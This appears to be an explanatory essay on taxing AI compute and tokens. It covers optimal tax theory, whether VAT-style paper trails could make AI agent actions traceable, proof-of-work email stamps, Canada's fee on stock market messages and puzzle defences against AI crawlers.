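Opponents of a tax on computing rely on a result that the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. It holds that a government in need of revenue should generally tax what people finally buy, not what companies use to produce it. Suppose a company can find a chair supplier by spending $10 on an AI agent or $10.50 on a clerk's time. A 10 percent tax on the agent raises its cost to $11, so the company uses the clerk. The search now uses 50 cents more in resources, and the government collects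 nothing from the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, say that taxing computing hardware now would be like "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Steel went into railways, ships and factories, and a tax on it would have raised the cost of everything they produced. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The article notes that the company had no part in it.)

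Korinek and Lockwood accept taxes on digital services such as AI assistants, on tokens and on robot services such as home cleaning, as long as only the final consumer pays. Someone who uses an assistant to choose a chair for their home would pay the tax, but the company in the chair job would not. Its customers would pay tax on what it sells, at a price that includes the cost of its AI. Korinek and Lockwood would collect these taxes through existing sales taxes or value-added tax.

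*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the technical version of their argument, also allows for taxes on computing hardware and robots, which could be a fallback if a government can't tax consumption enough. These taxes would matter more in a distant future where AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn, so little of it ever reaches a human consumer. In the simplest case, the best tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 percent a year.

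The steel comparison applies only to taxes meant to raise money. A footnote in the technical paper sets aside harm to others, including existential risk, and the paper's list of standard lessons includes taxing activities that harm other people. The comparison therefore doesn't refute Mowshowitz, who wants to discourage dangerous training, or rule out a tax set to match the pollution from a power station. Korinek and Lockwood also make an exception for taxes that steer invention. If compensating workers is costly, a tax on machines that replace them can be worth some lost efficiency, because it encourages inventors to build tools that help workers instead. They think this would stop working once human labour had lost most of its value.

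Exempting businesses also requires the government to tell business use from personal use. A freelance designer may use the same $20 subscription to draft invoices and plan a holiday. Goldin, Koehne and Lawson (2026), in *Optimal Taxation of Indistinguishable Activities*, point out that tax officials can't easily observe why someone bought a meal, a trip or a computer. The United States refuses the deduction for most everyday clothing, whatever the reason for the purchase. A government could likewise tax all cheap AI subscriptions, however they are used, but some of the tax would then fall on production.

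### Costs that pile up

Albrecht applies the same theory, arguing that a drug company, a weather service and an accountant may all depend on the same computing, so a tax on it spreads through everything they sell. He compares this with tariffs, where a 10 percent charge on imported car parts "becomes a 30% effective tax on the finished car".

The 30 percent figure makes sense as a share of the work done at the last stage. With $75 of parts and $25 of assembly, a tax of $7.50 is 30 percent of the $25. If the government taxes the parts only once, the tax can't come to 30 percent of the car's price, because the parts cost less than the car. An AI start-up that spends $75 on computing for every $100 of sales would likewise have $7.50 less for wages and profit.

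How much a tax accumulates depends on how often the government charges it. Suppose a company uses $100 of computing to make an AI service and adds $100 of work. An accountant then buys the service and adds another $200 of work. The table assumes that each seller passes on the tax and nothing more.

| 10 percent tax on | Final price | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $400.00 | none |
| The computing only | $410.00 | 2.5% |
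| The final sale only | $440.00 | 10% |
| Every sale along the way | $474.10 | 18.5% |

A tax on computing alone becomes a smaller share of a product's price as others add their work, and only a tax on every sale compounds. Albrecht's stronger objection is that a tax on computing is uneven, because it burdens products that use a lot of computing but not those that use none.

Albrecht also has practical objections. A legislature would have to decide whether a chip that renders a video game, or a phone that corrects spelling, is doing taxable computing. If the definition is narrow, companies will relabel what they do, and if it is broad, the tax will cover everything with a processor. Data centres can also move to Canada or the Gulf. Albrecht wonders whether the right tax is negative, a subsidy, because manufacturers may learn from making each chip how to make the next one at lower cost. But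 he distrusts arguments of this type, including his own. He has little objection to Korinek and Lockwood's tax on final users, which he regards as an ordinary sales tax that nobody should call a compute tax.

Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, also prefers a general shift towards taxing consumption. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model laws for US states, would go further. Its *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* would forbid states from taxing AI subscriptions more than similar software, or from imposing any tax specifically on the computing power used to develop or run AI.

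A state that adopted the model law could still apply its normal sales tax to chatbots, and could probably copy H.R. 10102, which covers large data centres whatever they compute. It could not have a special token tax, even one that only consumers paid. The model law only urges Congress to do the same, so it wouldn't block H.R. 10044, the federal token tax bill. It also leaves states free to give data centres special tax breaks, an odd gap in a law about neutrality.

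### When nobody knows what AI will do to jobs

A tax on AI may protect workers' wages if AI mostly replaces them, but it holds their wages down if AI mostly makes them more productive. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell extend a leading economic model of automation to compare policies in both situations. They find that any fixed tax or subsidy is "unacceptably fragile", because a policy designed for one situation causes large losses in the other.

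They conclude that the rate should change with real wages, taxing automation when wages fall and subsidising it when they rise. Of the policies they compared, only this one does some good in both situations. They would first even out the taxes on labour and capital, then add a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that an independent body adjusts. At an illustrative rate of 5 percent, the chair job would owe 50 cents in tax, and at minus 5 percent the government would pay 50 cents of the bill. The rate in H.R. 10044 also responds to the labour market, but it only rises from its starting level and can never become a subsidy.

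A recession could distort this rule's results as easily as those of the rule in H.R. 10044, so the independent body would have to isolate the effect of AI while economists still disagreed about it. A negative rate also invites fraud, because two companies could sell each other the same useless tokens and collect the subsidy each time, much as the owner of two wallets can inflate the count of agent payments.

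*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a reason to tax automation that doesn't depend on revenue. Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces them reduces demand for every company's products, including its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing one worker saves a company $30,000 but costs it and nine rivals $40,000 in lost profit, shared equally. The company loses only $4,000 and comes out $26,000 ahead, while the group is $10,000 worse off. Each company would do the same, even if all of them could foresee the result. A tax of $36,000, equal to the loss the company imposes on the other nine, would make the replacement unprofitable.

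Taxing AI for displacing workers is a standard case of taxing harm to others, so it fits the rules that Korinek and Lockwood start from. The argument applies only if displaced workers can't find new work quickly enough, and past generations of workers mostly did. The tax would also have to fall on replacing workers, which token use measures poorly. An agent that helps a clerk compare chairs may use as many tokens as one that replaces the clerk.

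### Who can still afford AI

A charge may do the most harm to people who can barely afford AI now. A 10 percent tax on cloud computing would mean that a student's $1,000 grant bought only about $909 worth, and a fixed charge per token would raise the price of the cheapest models by the largest percentage. Consumption taxes also tend to take a larger share of poor households' income, because those households save less. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can tax spending at progressive rates or return the money through benefits. That could work within one country, but it wouldn't help a user in Kenya who pays more because of an American electricity tax.

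Bornstein and Bedi reply that access is already very unequal without any charge. They estimate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 H100 chips, worth $3.6 billion, just to answer its users' questions. They hope their permits will help academics and small companies by letting them sell permits they don't need. But only companies above the FLOP threshold would receive permits, so most academics and start-ups would have none to sell.

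Thresholds and exemptions are the usual remedy, but they often fail to help the people they are meant for. Under H.R. 10102, a university with its own 900-kilowatt computer room would owe nothing, while a poorer college that rents computing from a large cloud company would probably pay the tax through its bill. A threshold based on a provider's revenue also gives no relief to a poor customer of a rich provider. Exempting schools or charities by name would reach them, but it would require checking who every customer is.

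Supporters of a charge also argue that leaving AI alone would not be neutral, because the tax system already favours software over labour. The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) summarises a 2020 paper in which the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the effective tax at 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, and roughly half the fall came from more generous write-offs. Since 2025, companies have had a permanent right to deduct the whole cost of such equipment in the first year.

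These figures can reverse the conclusion of the chair example. If about a quarter of the clerk's $10.50 is tax, the clerk's time costs less than $8 before tax, while very little of the agent's $10 is tax. In that case, the tax system was already leading the company to choose the more wasteful method, and a tax on the agent would correct that distortion.

Acemoglu and his colleagues calculate that, if other taxes stay as they are, the best automation tax would be 10.15 percent. A company would then automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent, and employment would rise by 1.14 percent. Setting the general taxes on labour and capital at their best levels would raise employment by 4 percent, so their results support broad reform over a special tax. Albrecht also advises fixing the imbalance between taxes on labour and capital before introducing a tax on machines.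 Restrepo seems to dislike a compute tax as well. Albrecht quotes him asking why anyone would want to raise the cost of everything that uses computing. An automation tax is narrower, since it applies where a machine takes over a person's task and not to other uses of computing, such as weather forecasting.

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while five big technology companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Some free-market writers also want to end the special favours. Leddy quotes Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who would start by "nixing all the subsidies" and expects companies to build their data centres anyway.

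The two sides disagree about what counts as a subsidy. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, who also appear in Leddy's article, defend the immediate write-off as neutral treatment of investment and object to removing it for AI data centres alone. Acemoglu and his colleagues consider it a large part of the bias against workers. Korinek and Lockwood think a tax system should usually spare the normal return on an investment. But they acknowledge that a company that borrows to buy its equipment can often deduct the interest as well, which may push its tax rate on that investment below zero.

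## Does charging for an action make it easier to trace?

A charge on each action looks more useful for tracing than one on a whole data centre, because each payment could lead to whoever made it. The argument has three premises:

1. Every charged action leaves a payment.
2. A payment identifies a payer.
3. The payer is the party who should answer for the action.

In simple cases, all three hold. If a company pays for model calls by card and its agent uses them badly, the card payment identifies the company. But people who want to trace AI systems are mostly concerned with harder cases.

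### From an action to a payment

Most ways of charging for AI don't produce a payment for each action. Someone with a $20 monthly subscription might send 600 requests and pay once. If a request on the 17th was for help with a fraud, the record of the payment on the 1st doesn't show it.

Companies that pay by the token have a similar problem. Their invoices combine many calls and, as Acharya notes, can arrive weeks after the work. Some companies reserve capacity, so all their agents share one pool at a price that doesn't depend on what each agent does. Even a bill broken down by agent doesn't separate each agent's jobs. If the purchasing agent did 3,000 jobs like the chair order in a month, the company would see a single $30,000 charge, which would include $10 for the job that went wrong.

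A yearly token tax like the one in H.R. 10044 would produce even less detailed records. Charging makes actions easiest to trace in systems like x402, where an agent can pay for each request separately.

Even a separate payment records only an amount and a time. Suppose one agent spends $10 on 200 calls to compare office chairs, and another spends $10 on 200 calls to write scam emails. Their payment records could look the same. Gong lists the information a market needs once an agent can start a payment, including who authorised it, what limits applied and whether the seller delivered. A payment message can also carry a description, but paying doesn't ensure that the description is true.

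### From a payment to a payer

Suppose a thief copies the chair company's API key and uses it to run their own agent. The provider bills the company, so the payment identifies the victim. The charge may still help the company discover the misuse, because a company that normally spends $1,000 a month will probably notice a bill for $9,000, though it probably won't notice an extra $10. To find the thief, the company needs other evidence, such as the network address the calls came from.

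A payment from a prepaid wallet can be genuine without identifying the payer. If the owner bought the coins from an exchange that checks passports, an investigator may be able to get the name from the exchange. If the coins have since passed through several other wallets, the investigator may not be able to identify the payer. Any identification comes from the passport check. A provider could make the same check before opening a free account, and its users would then be easier to trace than someone who pays from an anonymous wallet.

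### From the payer to the party who should answer

Suppose the chair company pays a research firm $50 to compare suppliers. The research firm pays a data broker $20 for delivery records, and the broker's agent buys $5 of model calls. The agent breaks into a supplier's website to get the records.

Three companies pay for this job. The model provider knows only the broker, the broker knows the research firm, and the research firm knows the chair company. The amounts don't match, and each firm may combine the job with others on a monthly invoice, so it could be hard to show that the three payments are for the same job.

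An investigator who did connect them would still have to decide who was at fault. The broker is the obvious candidate, since its agent broke in. But the research firm may have demanded records it knew nobody could get legally, or the chair company may have approved the method. Gong argues that each important step has to stay within the limits set by the person or institution at the top of the chain, even when the person or account involved had authorisation, but payments don't record those limits.

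Sometimes the party charged for an action is also the one it harms. When a company's agent pays a forged $40,000 invoice, the company loses that money and is also charged for the model calls. The forger may never have paid an AI provider anything.

### How value-added tax makes two firms report one sale

The best evidence that a charge can improve a record comes from value-added tax (VAT), which more than 160 countries use. Each firm charges the tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid on its purchases. *Does the Value-Added Tax Add Value?* (Brockmeyer, Mascagni and colleagues, 2023) explains that this helps with enforcement because the buyer reports the purchase to get the tax back, so the government can compare the buyer's figure with the seller's.

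Suppose a workshop sells a chair to a shop for $100, and the shop sells it to a customer for $150. At Chile's value-added tax rate of 19 percent, the workshop charges the shop $19 in tax and the shop charges the customer $28.50. The shop keeps $19 of that to recover the tax it paid the workshop, and sends the government the other $9.50.

If the workshop declares a sale of only $60, it saves $7.60 in tax. But the shop's claim for $19 implies a sale of $100, and the mismatch could expose the workshop. The shop could hide the mismatch by claiming for a $60 purchase, but it would then lose the same $7.60. Together, the two firms gain nothing from the lie unless the shop also hides some of its own sales.

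The buyer would save tax by exaggerating the purchase, while the seller wants to report a low figure. Because their incentives conflict, a figure that both report is more believable than either firm's word alone.

The customer who buys the chair from the shop has no tax to reclaim and no reason to report the sale, so the shop can leave it off its books without anyone's help. If it does, it has less need for a receipt from the workshop, and the shop and workshop may agree to hide the earlier sale too.

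A retail sales tax of 19 percent would also raise $28.50 on the chair, but only the shop would report it. The better record therefore comes from the buyer's right to reclaim the tax, and a charge without that right wouldn't produce such a record.

### The Chilean experiments

The economist Dina Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether this works in practice. Evasion is hard to measure directly because an auditor usually can't find a sale that has no receipt. So Pomeranz measured how firms reacted when they thought an audit had become more likely.

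The study covered 445,734 small and medium-sized firms. The Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 of them, chosen at random, saying it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 306,600 firms received no letter. The rest received either an appeal to civic duty or a routine notice about the tax authority's website, which let Pomeranz check whether any official letter would have the same effect as the audit warning.

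The warning raised the median firm's monthly VAT by 7.6 percent over the next four months, while the website notice had no detectable effect. Pomeranz then looked at 133,156 firms that sold both to other firms and to consumers, and measured the share that declared more of each type of sale than in the same month a year earlier. The warning raised that share by 1.33 percentage points for sales to consumers and by 0.12 points for sales to other firms, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

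If firms cheated equally on all sales, a warning should have the most effect where cheating is easiest to catch. But this warning had almost no effect on the sales that a buyer's records could expose, and Pomeranz concludes that firms were already cheating less on those sales. Because the comparison is between sales within the same firms, the result can't be explained by differences between firms, such as some owners being more honest than others. Other differences between the two kinds of sale could still explain it. For example, the letter may have made owners think of their retail customers.

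A second experiment looked at how the pressure spreads. The tax authority gave advance notice of an audit to half of 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms that it suspected of evasion. Because of delays and an earthquake, it audited only about 27 percent of the firms, but it identified 2,829 trading partners from their books. Suppliers of the firms with advance notice became 4.3 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. Customers of those firms showed no significant change. One would expect this pattern if firms that fear an audit start to insist on proper receipts, which then force their suppliers to declare their sales.

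Those small firms were already under the VAT system and had apparently evaded it anyway. Most Chilean firms kept their records in handwritten books, which officials saw only during an audit. Pomeranz considers the popular term "self-enforcement" misleading because the paper trail deters evasion only when firms believe someone may check it.

### Mismatches in other countries

Evidence from Pakistan supports the mechanism. The government there extended VAT to one stage of production at a time, and *Information, Asymmetric Incentives or Withholding?* finds that firms already in the system declared significantly more sales as their trading partners joined.

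Elsewhere, buyers' and sellers' reports often disagree. In Uganda, when one registered firm sells to another, both have to list the sale. Almunia, Hjort and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic or Confused Firms?*, found that the monthly totals differed 79 percent of the time. A quarter of firms consistently made errors that increased their own tax, and an incentive to keep accurate records doesn't help much if a firm isn't able to keep them.

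*Revenue consequences of VAT misreporting in Kenya* (Otindo, Muguchu and Sørensen, 2026) finds that the buyer and seller both reported only 17 percent of monthly firm-to-firm trades in 2016 and 44 percent in 2023. The government introduced electronic invoices during this period, though the study doesn't measure how much each reform contributed. By the end of 2023, net under-reported tax had fallen to about zero. Since more than half of that year's trades still appeared in only one firm's return, errors in opposite directions must have been cancelling out. An investigator tracing a particular trade needs an accurate record of it, even if accurate totals may be enough for a treasury.

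Otindo and colleagues also point out that a single mismatch doesn't show which firm is wrong. In 2018, Kenya began to reject buyers' claims automatically if the two reports differed. The system rejected some claims over rounding errors, and after taxpayers complained, the government dropped it within months.

In a later experiment in Uganda, firms corrected more mismatches when officials pointed them out. *Firm Networks and Tax Compliance* (Almunia, Henning and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,235 pairs of firms in which the seller had reported less than the buyer. The tax authority sent some pairs a letter listing up to three mismatches, addressed to the seller, the buyer or both. Those pairs corrected 23.8 percent of the listed mismatches, compared with 1.6 percent among pairs that got no letter. Sellers made most of the corrections. Even when only the buyer got a letter, the seller was more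 likely than the buyer to correct its return, so buyers must have passed on the warning.

But the sellers ended up paying little extra tax. On average, they reported $512 more in monthly sales to registered firms and $309 less in sales to consumers, and their tax rose by only $13 a month. Many had apparently been recording sales to firms as sales to consumers, which nobody can check. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that most firms in Ecuador that were sent letters about revenue missing from their income tax returns ignored them. Firms that added revenue also declared 96 cents of new costs for every dollar they added.

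These results are disappointing for tax officials. But the Ugandan letters did improve the record of who had sold what to whom, revealing about $300,000 of sales between firms that the sellers hadn't previously reported. A charge can improve a record without raising much money, as long as the authorities check the record and act on what they find.

### A seller with two reasons to lie

An AI provider that charges by the token and owes a tax on tokens has an incentive to overstate usage to its customers and understate it to the government. Irwin and colleagues expect a dishonest provider to do both.

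Suppose the provider bills the chair company for 2.4 million tokens instead of the actual 2 million and reports 1.6 million to the tax office. The company pays $12 for a $10 job, and the provider owes 80 cents in tax at a 10 percent rate. If the tax office sees the company's invoice, it can compare the $12 with the $8 the provider declared. To avoid a mismatch, the provider has to give both the same figure, so it can't overcharge the customer without paying more tax.

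The extra tax is a weak deterrent, though, because the provider pays only 20 cents more tax on the $2 it gains by overcounting. If it reports the same false count of 2.4 million tokens to both the chair company and the treasury, the two figures match. Comparing them protects the treasury from losing tax, but the chair company still needs its own way to check the count.

The tax office also has to obtain the customer's figure. Irwin and colleagues would exempt business use, so the chair company would have no tax to reclaim and no reason to send in its invoice. The exemption would also tempt providers to describe sales to consumers as sales to businesses, the reverse of what the Ugandan sellers did. Irwin and colleagues would instead use cloud companies' logs, but those companies would get no tax refund that depends on the count and may not want to upset a large customer. They would need a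 legal penalty to give them the motive that a VAT buyer already has.

The table shows how three designs would treat the chair job at a 10 percent rate, assuming the provider adds the tax to its price.

| Design | Tax added to the $10 bill | Tax the company gets back | Does the buyer report the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business use exempt | None | None | No |
| Business use taxed, with no refund | $1 | None | No |
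| Value-added tax | $1 | $1 | Yes, to get the $1 back |

The exemption and the value-added tax cost the company the same, apart from paperwork, but only the value-added tax requires the company to report the purchase. H.R. 10044 would tax business use without a refund, so it wouldn't create a second report either.

A value-added tax on tokens alone would be awkward to run. Most companies that buy tokens don't resell them, so they would collect no token tax from which to subtract what they had paid. The government would have to refund them in cash, and people could use fake invoices to claim refunds. To guard against this kind of fraud, Chile stamps and numbers receipts in advance and automatically audits any firm that asks for a cash refund. It would be simpler to include tokens in a general VAT, as many countries already do with digital services. The United States, which Brockmeyer and colleagues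 describe as the only major economy without a VAT, would have to create one first.

Even a good VAT would leave the same gap as in Chile, because people who use chatbots at home have nothing to reclaim, and neither do businesses too small to register for the tax. A scammer with a personal subscription would have nothing to reclaim either. Brockmeyer and colleagues also cite evidence from Brazil and India that unregistered firms tend to trade with one another, outside the chain of receipts. The tax would therefore most improve the records of established companies, which are usually the easiest to find already.

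### What the second party can't supply

VAT could help a little in tracing the break-in at the supplier's website. The chair company's tax claim would identify the research firm, the research firm's claim would identify the broker, and the broker's would identify the model provider. An investigator with access to tax records would then know which firms to question. But a Ugandan firm's return lists only the trading partner's tax number, the amount and the date for each sale. A return like that would show that the broker bought model calls in March, but would not record the break-in.

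A government could try to get the content recorded by taxing some actions more heavily than others, for example at 1 percent for comparing prices and 10 percent for making payments. Providers would then have to classify each call by purpose. But buyers and providers would lack the conflict of interest that keeps VAT records fairly accurate. If the buyer couldn't reclaim the tax, both sides would save money by calling everything a price comparison. If the buyer could reclaim all of it, they wouldn't care which label the provider used.

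Agreeing on the amount also does little to establish who is to blame. If a provider denied having worked for the company that paid the forged invoice, matching tax records would disprove the denial, but they wouldn't show whether a person should have approved the payment.

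## Do small charges change what machines do?

Slesinsky wanted his tax to make people think twice before leaving a model running in a loop. No government appears to have charged for individual AI actions yet, so nobody knows from experience whether it would. But people have tried to slow other automated activity with small charges since the early 1990s, first on email, then on stock exchanges and websites.

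### Postage paid in computing time

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, the computer scientists Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed a way to deter junk email without charging senders money. They considered postage, but thought it would discourage people from writing to friends or sending long files to colleagues.

Instead, the sender's computer would have to do a calculation based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The recipient's mail program would check the answer and discard the message if it was wrong. In one example, the calculation takes 10 seconds and the check takes a hundredth of a second. Someone writing a message would hardly notice the delay, but a computer running all day could send only 8,640 messages.

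The calculation must also take about a thousand times as long for a thousand messages as for one. The simplest calculation they suggest is finding a square root in remainder arithmetic. For example, 5 is a square root of 2 when the divisor is 23, because 5 squared is 25, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes roughly a thousand by the best known methods when the divisor is about 300 digits long.

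Even this first proposal had exceptions. Each user would keep a list of frequent correspondents who could write to them without doing the calculation. Conference organizers sending out a call for papers could pay a central authority, which would use a secret shortcut to produce the answers with little computation.

Adam Back had the same idea independently in 1997 and called it Hashcash. As Back (2002), in *Hashcash*, describes it, there is no central authority and no shortcut. The sender's program does the usual proof-of-work search, trying one number after another with the recipient's address and the date until the hash starts with enough zeros. Each bit of the hash has an even chance of being zero, so if the recipient demands k zeros,

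average number of tries = 2^k

Each extra zero therefore doubles the work. For illustration, the times in the table assume a computer that makes a million tries per second.

| Zero bits required | Average number of tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 21 | 2,097,152 | 2 seconds |
| 22 | 4,194,304 | 4 seconds |
| 26 | 67,108,864 | 67 seconds |

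The solution serves as a stamp, and the recipient's program keeps a list of used stamps until they expire, so nobody can use one twice.

Back noted that a version of Hashcash for busy servers favours users with fast processors, who get more connections because they solve more puzzles per second. The gap has since widened. Bitcoin uses the same kind of puzzle, and specialised chips like those built to mine it could make Hashcash stamps about a thousand times faster than a home computer.

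### How long the puzzle would have to be

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton tried to work out how long a puzzle would have to take to stop spam. They estimated that people were sending 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers 47 billion. The average computer on the internet sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

They first considered a spammer who buys computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day to run, including its purchase price, and the spammer wants to make another $1 a day from it. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, the machine has to send 40,000 emails a day, so a puzzle that takes 2.2 seconds per email would be enough to make the business unattractive.

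But if spam became scarce, spammers could charge advertisers more than the going rate, and they had charged as much as 0.1 cents per email in the past. About 3 spam emails in 100,000 led to a sale, so at that price an advertiser would pay around $33 per sale. Many could afford it, since a mortgage lead was worth $50 and some companies sold fake medicines for $59.95 that cost them $2.50. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer has to send only 2,000 emails a day from each machine, and the puzzle has to last 43 seconds to limit a machine to that number. Even then, spam for the most profitable products would make money.

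Laurie and Clayton thought spammers were more likely to use other people's computers, which they were already taking over with viruses. If a million hijacked machines solved puzzles in the background, their owners might never notice. To cut spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, each machine could send no more than 250 messages a day, so each message would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

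| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack a million computers |
|---|---|---|
| Most emails a machine can send per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Time per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Daily computing for a machine that sends 60 emails | 43 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |

An average sender could just manage the longer puzzle if the computer stayed on all day. But many people send more than average, and many switch on their computer only when they want to write. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that the puzzles would hinder 5 percent of legitimate senders under the looser limit and 13 percent under the stricter one.

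The problem was that although spammers sent far more than other people, a limit low enough to hurt them was only about four times what an average legitimate machine sent. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between the work honest users do and the work attackers can manage.

This was a calculation that nobody tested by requiring a stamp on every email. Its input figures were also rough, because estimates of the number of virus-infected computers were little better than guesses. Still, CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* called it the definitive analysis, and Shostack + Friends' *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) said five years later that its writer had still not seen a full refutation.

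### Charging only strangers and suspects

The replies mostly accept the calculation and try to spare legitimate senders. Back pointed out that the calculation ignored schemes that charge only for the first message to a stranger. Laurie answered in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such schemes might well change the figures but would bring many complications, and that he and Clayton had wanted to test proof of work alone. For his own email, Back was using Hashcash stamps to make a filter less likely to discard a message wrongly, but messages without a stamp could still get through.

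*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposes varying the computing time required to send an email according to the sender's behaviour. A new sender has to do 350 seconds of work per email. This falls to 10 seconds after 14 emails with no sign of spam, but one detected spam message raises it to 350 again for the next 14. In a simulation with a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate mail, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and legitimate senders spent 52.

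The legitimate senders faced a charge about five times the basic rate because of the filter's mistakes. With a 1 percent error rate, the chance that at least one of a sender's last 14 emails was wrongly flagged is about 13 percent, and each mistake adds another 14 long puzzles. The scheme also depends on a filter that recognises 99 percent of spam, and a mail provider with such a filter could throw the spam away. The charge would be useful mainly for deterring spammers from sending it. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, also suggested using existing spam filters to decide which senders to charge.

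In practice, email systems came to rely on filters rather than stamps. The widely used filter SpamAssassin counted Hashcash stamps in an email's favor for many years, but its developers began removing the feature in 2019. Microsoft designed its own stamp and later abandoned it.

### Canada's fee on stock market messages

Stock exchanges provide better evidence, because regulators have charged automated traders and researchers could compare their behaviour before and after. On 1 April 2012, IIROC, the organisation that polices trading on Canada's stock markets, began charging for messages. A message is an order to buy or sell, a change to an order, a cancellation or a completed trade. IIROC had previously charged only for trading. Flanagan (2012) reports in *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* that IIROC wanted the fees to reflect what was driving its costs, and that the growing number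 of messages had made the markets more expensive to monitor. It wasn't trying to slow traders down.

The fee fell mainly on high-frequency traders, whose computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. Many are market makers, which offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the bid-ask spread. When news arrives, a market maker has to change its offers before someone else trades at the old price, so it sends many orders that never lead to a trade.

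Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared March with April 2012 for 248 large companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange. They identified 94 trader accounts that sent unusually many messages, both in total and per trade. These made up less than 3 percent of accounts but sent more than four-fifths of all messages. After the fee began, they sent about 31 percent fewer messages.

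The fee was roughly $0.00022 per message in April. All amounts are in Canadian dollars, which were then worth about the same as US dollars. The average account in the group sent about 250,000 messages a day on the exchange, which would have cost about $55.

The effect was surprisingly large for such a small charge. Malinova and colleagues plausibly suggest that traders didn't know in advance that the fee would be small. IIROC divided its costs among traders according to their share of all messages, so a trader could predict its bill only by guessing how many messages everyone else would send. If several heavy users left the market, those who stayed could face a much larger bill. The drop may therefore be partly a response to the risk of a high fee.

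The reform also raised the charge for each trade from about 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents. At the group's average of 5,000 trades a day, this would have added $165 to an account's daily costs, three times as much as the message fee. This makes it harder to attribute the whole change to the message fee, although the trade fee rose for everyone and the message fee affected this group much more than others.

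Market conditions could also have changed between March and April. Malinova and colleagues adjusted for volatility using an American index, and noted that there was no comparable drop in messages on American markets at the time. But they had no group of similar Canadian shares exempt from the fee, which would have made the test stronger.

### Who paid for the quieter market

As the number of messages fell, the bid-ask spread rose by 9 percent, so a spread of 2 cents would have become about 2.2 cents. One would expect this if some of the missing messages had been useful. A market maker that updates its prices less often runs a greater risk of trading at an outdated price, and it widens the spread to cover it.

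In the 2013 study, large institutions paid the wider spread when they accepted someone else's price, but also earned more when others accepted theirs. For small private investors, the change in spreads was not statistically significant. They still lost something, because their own standing offers to buy and sell became less profitable. A later version of the study did find wider spreads for them. According to Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, it put the increase at 0.9 basis points, or 90 cents on a $10,000 trade. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.)

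Korajczyk and Murphy studied the same fee using different records, which covered all Canadian exchanges. In the three months after the fee began, high-frequency traders placed about 21 percent fewer orders and made about 15 percent fewer trades than in the three months before.

They then looked at what happened to investors who were buying or selling at least $100,000 of shares. Such investors usually split a large purchase into many small ones so that nobody notices it. Fast traders can sometimes detect the pattern and raise their prices before the purchase is complete. The fee made these rapid adjustments more expensive, so large purchases pushed prices up less than before. All investors, however, paid the wider spread. Korajczyk and Murphy's estimates for the two effects combine to give

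change in cost, in basis points = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(size of trade ÷ $100,000)

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Size of trade | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | $30 more |
| $500,000 | $71 more |
| $2.1 million | about the same |
| $5 million | $417 less |

Only the largest 7 percent of these trades were above the break-even point, but they made up about 45 percent of the money traded in the sample. The fee therefore moved costs from very large investors to smaller ones, which IIROC had not intended. Investors with a record of profitable trades gained the most, presumably because fast traders had the most to learn from watching them.

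These studies show that a charge can reduce automated activity by a fifth or more, but not that the market improved as a result. A regulator worried only about the number of messages would consider the fee a success, while a small investor would have reason to complain.

In 2013, Italy tried a more selective charge, a tax of 0.02 percent on the value of orders that a computer cancelled or changed within half a second. It applied only when such orders made up more than 60 percent of what a trader sent in a day. On a €10,000 order, the tax was €2, thousands of times the Canadian fee per message. Yet a trader could avoid it by waiting slightly longer before cancelling, which may be what the government wanted. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of such a tax's effect, because if every trader waited, the tax would raise nothing but still change how they trade.

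### Puzzles and prices for web crawlers

Some websites have recently revived proof of work as a defence against AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. Some crawlers request so many pages that small websites slow down or crash. Anubis, a free program that became popular in 2025, makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before showing the site.

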